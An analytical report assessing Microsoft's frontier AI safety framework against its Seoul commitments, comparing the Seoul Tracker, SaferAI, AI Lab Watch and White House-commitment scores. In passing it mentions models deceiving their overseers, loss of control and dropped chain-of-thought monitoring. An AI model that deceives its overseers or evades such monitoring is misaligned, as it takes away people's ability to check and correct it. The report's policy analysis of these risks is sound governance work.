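| Meta | Limits access to a core research team | Limits access to a few experts, with protection as far as "commercially practicable" |

Microsoft's description of high security is about as clear as most other companies' descriptions. Anthropic was more precise, listing the attackers it considered and the evidence it would need, including audit plans. Precise wording also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats its security had to withstand. Stelling and colleagues could point this out because the old and new texts were specific enough to compare.

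At the critical level, Microsoft was vaguer than Google DeepMind or G42, though it at least admitted it didn't have an answer. OpenAI didn't have one either, but it took the stricter position of promising to stop development until it did.

### What changed in February 2026

Microsoft's revision left most of its approach to mitigation unchanged. The security tiers, the target of low or medium risk and the three-part case are almost word for word the same, and Microsoft again said that security for critical models needs further work. This slightly weakens the argument from immature science, because Microsoft had expected to revise the framework significantly as the science advanced, but a year later it had added few specifics about safeguards. It also now plans to discuss improvements at least every twelve months instead of every six, a change it attributed to legal obligations.

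The most substantial addition is a process for serious incidents. When someone identifies one, Microsoft now commits to investigate it, report it to regulators and affected customers as appropriate, fix the problem and then review its own policies. Version 1 had little more than channels for reporting concerns and a promise to address them.

Microsoft also now refers to RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights. It does not specify which level a high-risk or critical-risk model needs, so its reference is less informative than Google DeepMind's.

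Microsoft's framework no longer mentions one measure from version 1, automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Microsoft had promised this only "as appropriate", so removing it weakens the written commitment slightly. But the signatories promised in Seoul to explain changes of approach publicly, and the change log doesn't mention this removal, unless "other edits" includes it.

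Microsoft's framework does not yet set risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so mitigations for these risks have no low or medium rating to reach. Microsoft relies partly on a rule that forbids customers from using its services for harmful manipulation.

### Against the Commitment III checklist

1. **How Microsoft identifies mitigations.** This is the thinnest part. Microsoft promises measures "tailored to observed risks" without explaining how staff choose them. The risk models that it added in 2026 identify the technical step that holds an attacker back, which would be a natural place to aim a safeguard, but Microsoft describes using them only for testing.
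2. **How it implements them.** The order of steps is clear, and so is who makes the final decision. Microsoft did not assign responsibility for building the safeguards or for the second evaluation.
3. **Changes to the system's behaviour.** Refusal training meets this item for weapons and hacking. Microsoft has no comparable measure for autonomy.
4. **Security for unreleased weights.** Microsoft meets this item for high models, with a named class of attacker and concrete measures. For critical models it has published only a provisional plan.
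5. **Connection to defined thresholds.** For the three original capabilities the connection is explicit, since every model has to end up at low or medium. But a reader could not predict how well the safeguards would have to work before Microsoft lowered a rating.

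## Fulfilment and quality in the Seoul Tracker's verdict

The Seoul Tracker gives each of the sixteen original signatories a verdict on whether it fulfilled its promises and a separate letter grade for the quality of its policy. A mirrored copy of the tracker lists Microsoft among six companies marked "Fulfilled". Microsoft's grade was at most B-, because no company got a higher one.

The Midas Project, a campaigning nonprofit founded in early 2024, runs the tracker. It depends on donations and, for most of its campaign work, on unpaid volunteers. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, launched the tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he told readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented.

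### The verdict on Microsoft

The Midas Project assessed companies on "five key components" of the promise, the same number as Commitments I to V, which are about managing risk. In a press release of 19 February 2025, it announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every component publicly. Six companies received an F. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, which is the only passing grade in the press release.

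The tracker's compliance count has been cited more widely than its grades. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker's finding that six firms fully met the commitments, four partially met them and six fell short, but omits the letter grades. Full compliance therefore looks better in that report than it did to Johnston, who thought both compliance and quality were much worse than they should have been.

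Microsoft's framework was two days old when the tracker went online, so the launch verdict on Microsoft can only have been based on the document itself. The document is nearly enough to assess Commitment III, but for Commitment I, "Fulfilled" can mean only that Microsoft had published a method of assessing risk.

In the press release, The Midas Project names Microsoft in only one criticism, that thresholds are "vague and non-comprehensive" at every company. Both words fit Microsoft's first version. Its high level for weapons depends on "meaningful uplift", a phrase that Stelling and colleagues also called vague because companies don't specify what counts as meaningful. In February 2025, Microsoft also had no threshold for a model that deceives its overseers, a risk that The Midas Project credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing.

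Strictly, this complaint is about Commitment II, but the problem also weakens Commitments I and III, which rely on the thresholds. If a threshold is loosely worded, testers can move a model from high to medium by interpreting the threshold generously, even if no one has improved the safeguards. Where there is no threshold, as with deception in 2025, the framework gives testers no reason to look for the risk and gives engineers no target to meet.

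### Keeping a promise badly

A company can easily comply with the Seoul text and still get a mediocre grade, because the text mostly calls for definitions and explanations and rarely specifies how precise they must be. For example, a company that promises to keep risk below "meaningful uplift" has set a threshold, so a grader can mark that component as fulfilled and still give the policy a poor grade for vagueness.

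The questions of fulfilment and quality overlap. In another LessWrong comment from the time of the summit, Johnston objected to disclaimers in two other companies' policies. Meta limited its protections against theft to what was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether policies with such disclaimers "really count as fulfilling a commitment", given that the Seoul text contains no exception for measures that are costly or that rivals have not adopted.

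Microsoft's framework holds up fairly well against this objection. It often uses the phrase "as appropriate", but no clause lets the company cite the cost of safeguards as a reason to abandon its central rule of releasing models only at low or medium risk. It does let testers consider what other available models already make possible, which could lower a risk rating. This loophole is smaller than Google's, but it could also weaken the commitment.

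Johnston had hoped that companies would compete to have the best policy, or at least try out practices that regulators could later adopt. Neither seemed to be happening in February 2025, when the policies differed mostly "in how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". Things had not obviously improved by July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that the largest ones had weakened key safety commitments. It again gave its top grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

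### The framework on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who did their scoring at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, examined Microsoft's framework in much more detail. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Each area's score is a weighted average, and the four areas count equally towards the overall score.

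Microsoft scored 18% overall (19% in an appendix), the same as Amazon and the median. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

| Area | Microsoft | Median | Best | Main reasons for Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | No justification for its choice of risks, and no sign of risk modelling |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 13% | 17% | 28% | Loose thresholds, and a vague trigger for pausing |
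| Risk treatment | 28% | 21% | 41% | Good plans for security and testing, but thin safeguards against misuse |
| Risk governance | 24% | 20% | 49% | Named decision-makers and internal audit, but no risk committee |

These percentages do not measure how fully Microsoft kept its Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 51%. Some criteria go well beyond the Seoul text. One is whether a company states its acceptable level of risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, and all twelve companies scored zero on it.

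Microsoft's 7% for risk identification ties it for last place with Naver and Cohere. It scored 0% for justifying the risks it left out, 0% for looking for unknown risks, 5% for risk modelling, and 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks. The zero for unknown risks barely separates Microsoft from the other companies, because none scored above 10%. The missing justification is a fairer criticism, because assessing three risks thoroughly doesn't show that they are the right three to assess.

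Microsoft does not seem to have answered either grader directly, but its submission to the OECD contains a partial defence. There, Microsoft describes a wider governance programme with a taxonomy of risks that it regularly updates, and presents the tracked capabilities as the risks that need extra steps. If that is accurate, the company identifies some risks outside the framework. Stelling and colleagues would not have counted this work, because they scored only frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while other documents may describe something the company did once.

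Microsoft has also revised the text since then, and the 2026 version has a section on identifying tracked capabilities, as well as the risk modelling and the two new capabilities described earlier. The 7% is therefore probably out of date, although adding risks without levels would raise the 13% score for analysis less.

### What the scores mean for Commitments I and III

SaferAI's four areas do not match the Seoul commitments, and the headline figures of 7% and 13% make Microsoft's risk assessment look worse than the detailed scores do. Stelling and colleagues put model testing under risk treatment, although it is the core of Commitment I. Microsoft scored 75% for making its testers try as hard as a realistic attacker would, and 75% for how often it repeats its evaluations. Its overall score for monitoring capabilities was 50%, second only to Anthropic's 64%.

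Microsoft would probably lose some of those points under the 2026 revision, which no longer calls for repeating the deeper assessment every six months. The revision may therefore have raised Microsoft's score for choosing risks while lowering its score for measuring them.

On mitigations, the subject of Commitment III, the results vary more:

- **Security against theft:** 49%, behind only Amazon's 74%. Stelling and colleagues credited Microsoft with specific measures for high-risk models. Amazon gave nearly three pages to its security, down to the encryption standards.
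- **Safeguards in the product:** 25%, partly because Microsoft did not tie them to risk levels. The best score was only 40%.
- **Measures against loss of control:** 5%. The whole industry is weak here, and OpenAI led with 30%.
- **Checking that mitigations keep working:** 4%, against 43% for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The 4% is the most damaging figure for Microsoft, and it is relevant to both promises, because under Commitment I companies should consider how well their mitigations work. Microsoft does retest models after adding safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues gave it some credit for that elsewhere. But people find new ways around safeguards after release, and the framework had almost nothing on how staff would notice that a safeguard that had passed testing no longer worked.

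Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework commits to a practice but not how good the practice is, so a company could score well by defining a threshold precisely, even if it set the threshold far too high. They disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which finished third with 24%. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism, and Microsoft's figures don't depend on G42's.

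Their ranking also differs from the tracker's verdict. The Midas Project found Meta, among other companies, short on some component, yet Meta scored 21%, three points more than Microsoft. Much of Meta's score came from concrete threat scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. A company can omit something it promised and still be more specific about the rest than a company that covered everything.

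### Scores of 3% and 73%

Two other assessments of conduct gave Microsoft very different scores. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, gave the company 3% in July 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave it 73% on eight promises companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards.

| What was graded | Standard | Microsoft | Other companies |
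|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, in the tracker | Whether each component is fulfilled, and how well | "Fulfilled", B- at most | Anthropic B- |
| Text of the framework, by SaferAI | Risk management in high-risk industries | 18% | Anthropic 34%, Meta 21% |
| Conduct, by AI Lab Watch | Practices against extreme risks | 3% | Google DeepMind 20%, Meta 5% |
| Publicly disclosed conduct | The White House commitments | 73% | OpenAI 83%, average 52% |

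The lowest and highest percentages both measure what Microsoft did, so a gap between its words and deeds doesn't explain the spread. The scores differ because they cover different actions. The White House promises include rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made content and researching harms to society. A large software company with a long-standing security programme can do many of these things without ever testing whether a model could help with weapons. AI Lab Watch concentrated on extreme risks, so such work counted for little in its scores.

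AI Lab Watch's harsh marking also explains part of the gap, since even Google DeepMind got only 20%. But harsh marking can't explain why Microsoft's relative position changed too, from well above average on the White House promises to below Meta on AI Lab Watch.

Microsoft's unusual place in the industry is probably another part of the explanation. In July 2025 it had yet to release any of the MAI models described earlier and relied heavily on OpenAI's. A grader looking for dangerous-capability tests on Microsoft's own frontier models would have found little, either because the company had neglected the tests or because it had few models that needed them, and the 3% score doesn't show which.

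Neither figure is a good basis for judging Commitments I and III. The White House promise closest to Commitment III was about protecting model weights, and companies averaged only 17% on it. An overall score of 73% could therefore include a poor result on protecting weights. The AI Lab Watch score is closer in subject, but it covers practices that Microsoft never promised in Seoul. SaferAI's detailed scores are the most useful for these two commitments, though they assess only a text.

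### What an outside compliance review would add

All of these graders worked only from what companies had published. In a third-party compliance review, an independent firm gets access to a company's internal records and staff to check whether the company followed its own framework.

Outsiders already catch some failures. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. This was easy to see because a model card is a public document. Johnston publicised a subtler case at OpenAI, where outside testers, and the company in its own dangerous-capability tests, had examined a near-final version of the o1 model instead of the one released. This became clear only because OpenAI added it to its published report on the model. A skipped internal test would normally leave no public trace.

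For Microsoft, a reviewer could check whether anyone screened MAI-Thinking-1 and, if the company decided the model was out of scope, who decided and why. The reviewer could also check whether repeat screenings took place on time, who ran the evaluation after mitigation, and whether executives had the results before they approved a release. The tracker's "Fulfilled" on Commitment I would then be a judgment of how Microsoft used its method, rather than of the method itself.

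G42 committed to annual external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic committed to an external review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Microsoft scored 10% on this criterion because it acknowledged the value of learning from outsiders but didn't promise an audit. It had the best score of the twelve for internal audit. Its internal auditors can see everything an outside firm would ask for, but they work for the company they are checking.

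A review limited to procedure would accept Microsoft's thresholds as written. Staff who read "meaningful uplift" generously would pass if they completed the paperwork. A better review would record how staff interpreted the phrase for each model. After three or four models, outsiders would have a fair idea of where Microsoft sets the threshold, even if the framework never became more exact. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that auditing can provide accountability where a company's public wording is vague.

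Much would depend on the terms of the review. Microsoft would choose and presumably pay the reviewer, who might lack the expertise to challenge its scientists. Microsoft would also have good reasons to keep details of its security and dangerous test results out of the published version. None of the twelve companies has committed to letting outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. If Microsoft could edit the reviewer's conclusions, the public would learn little more than it does from an internal audit.
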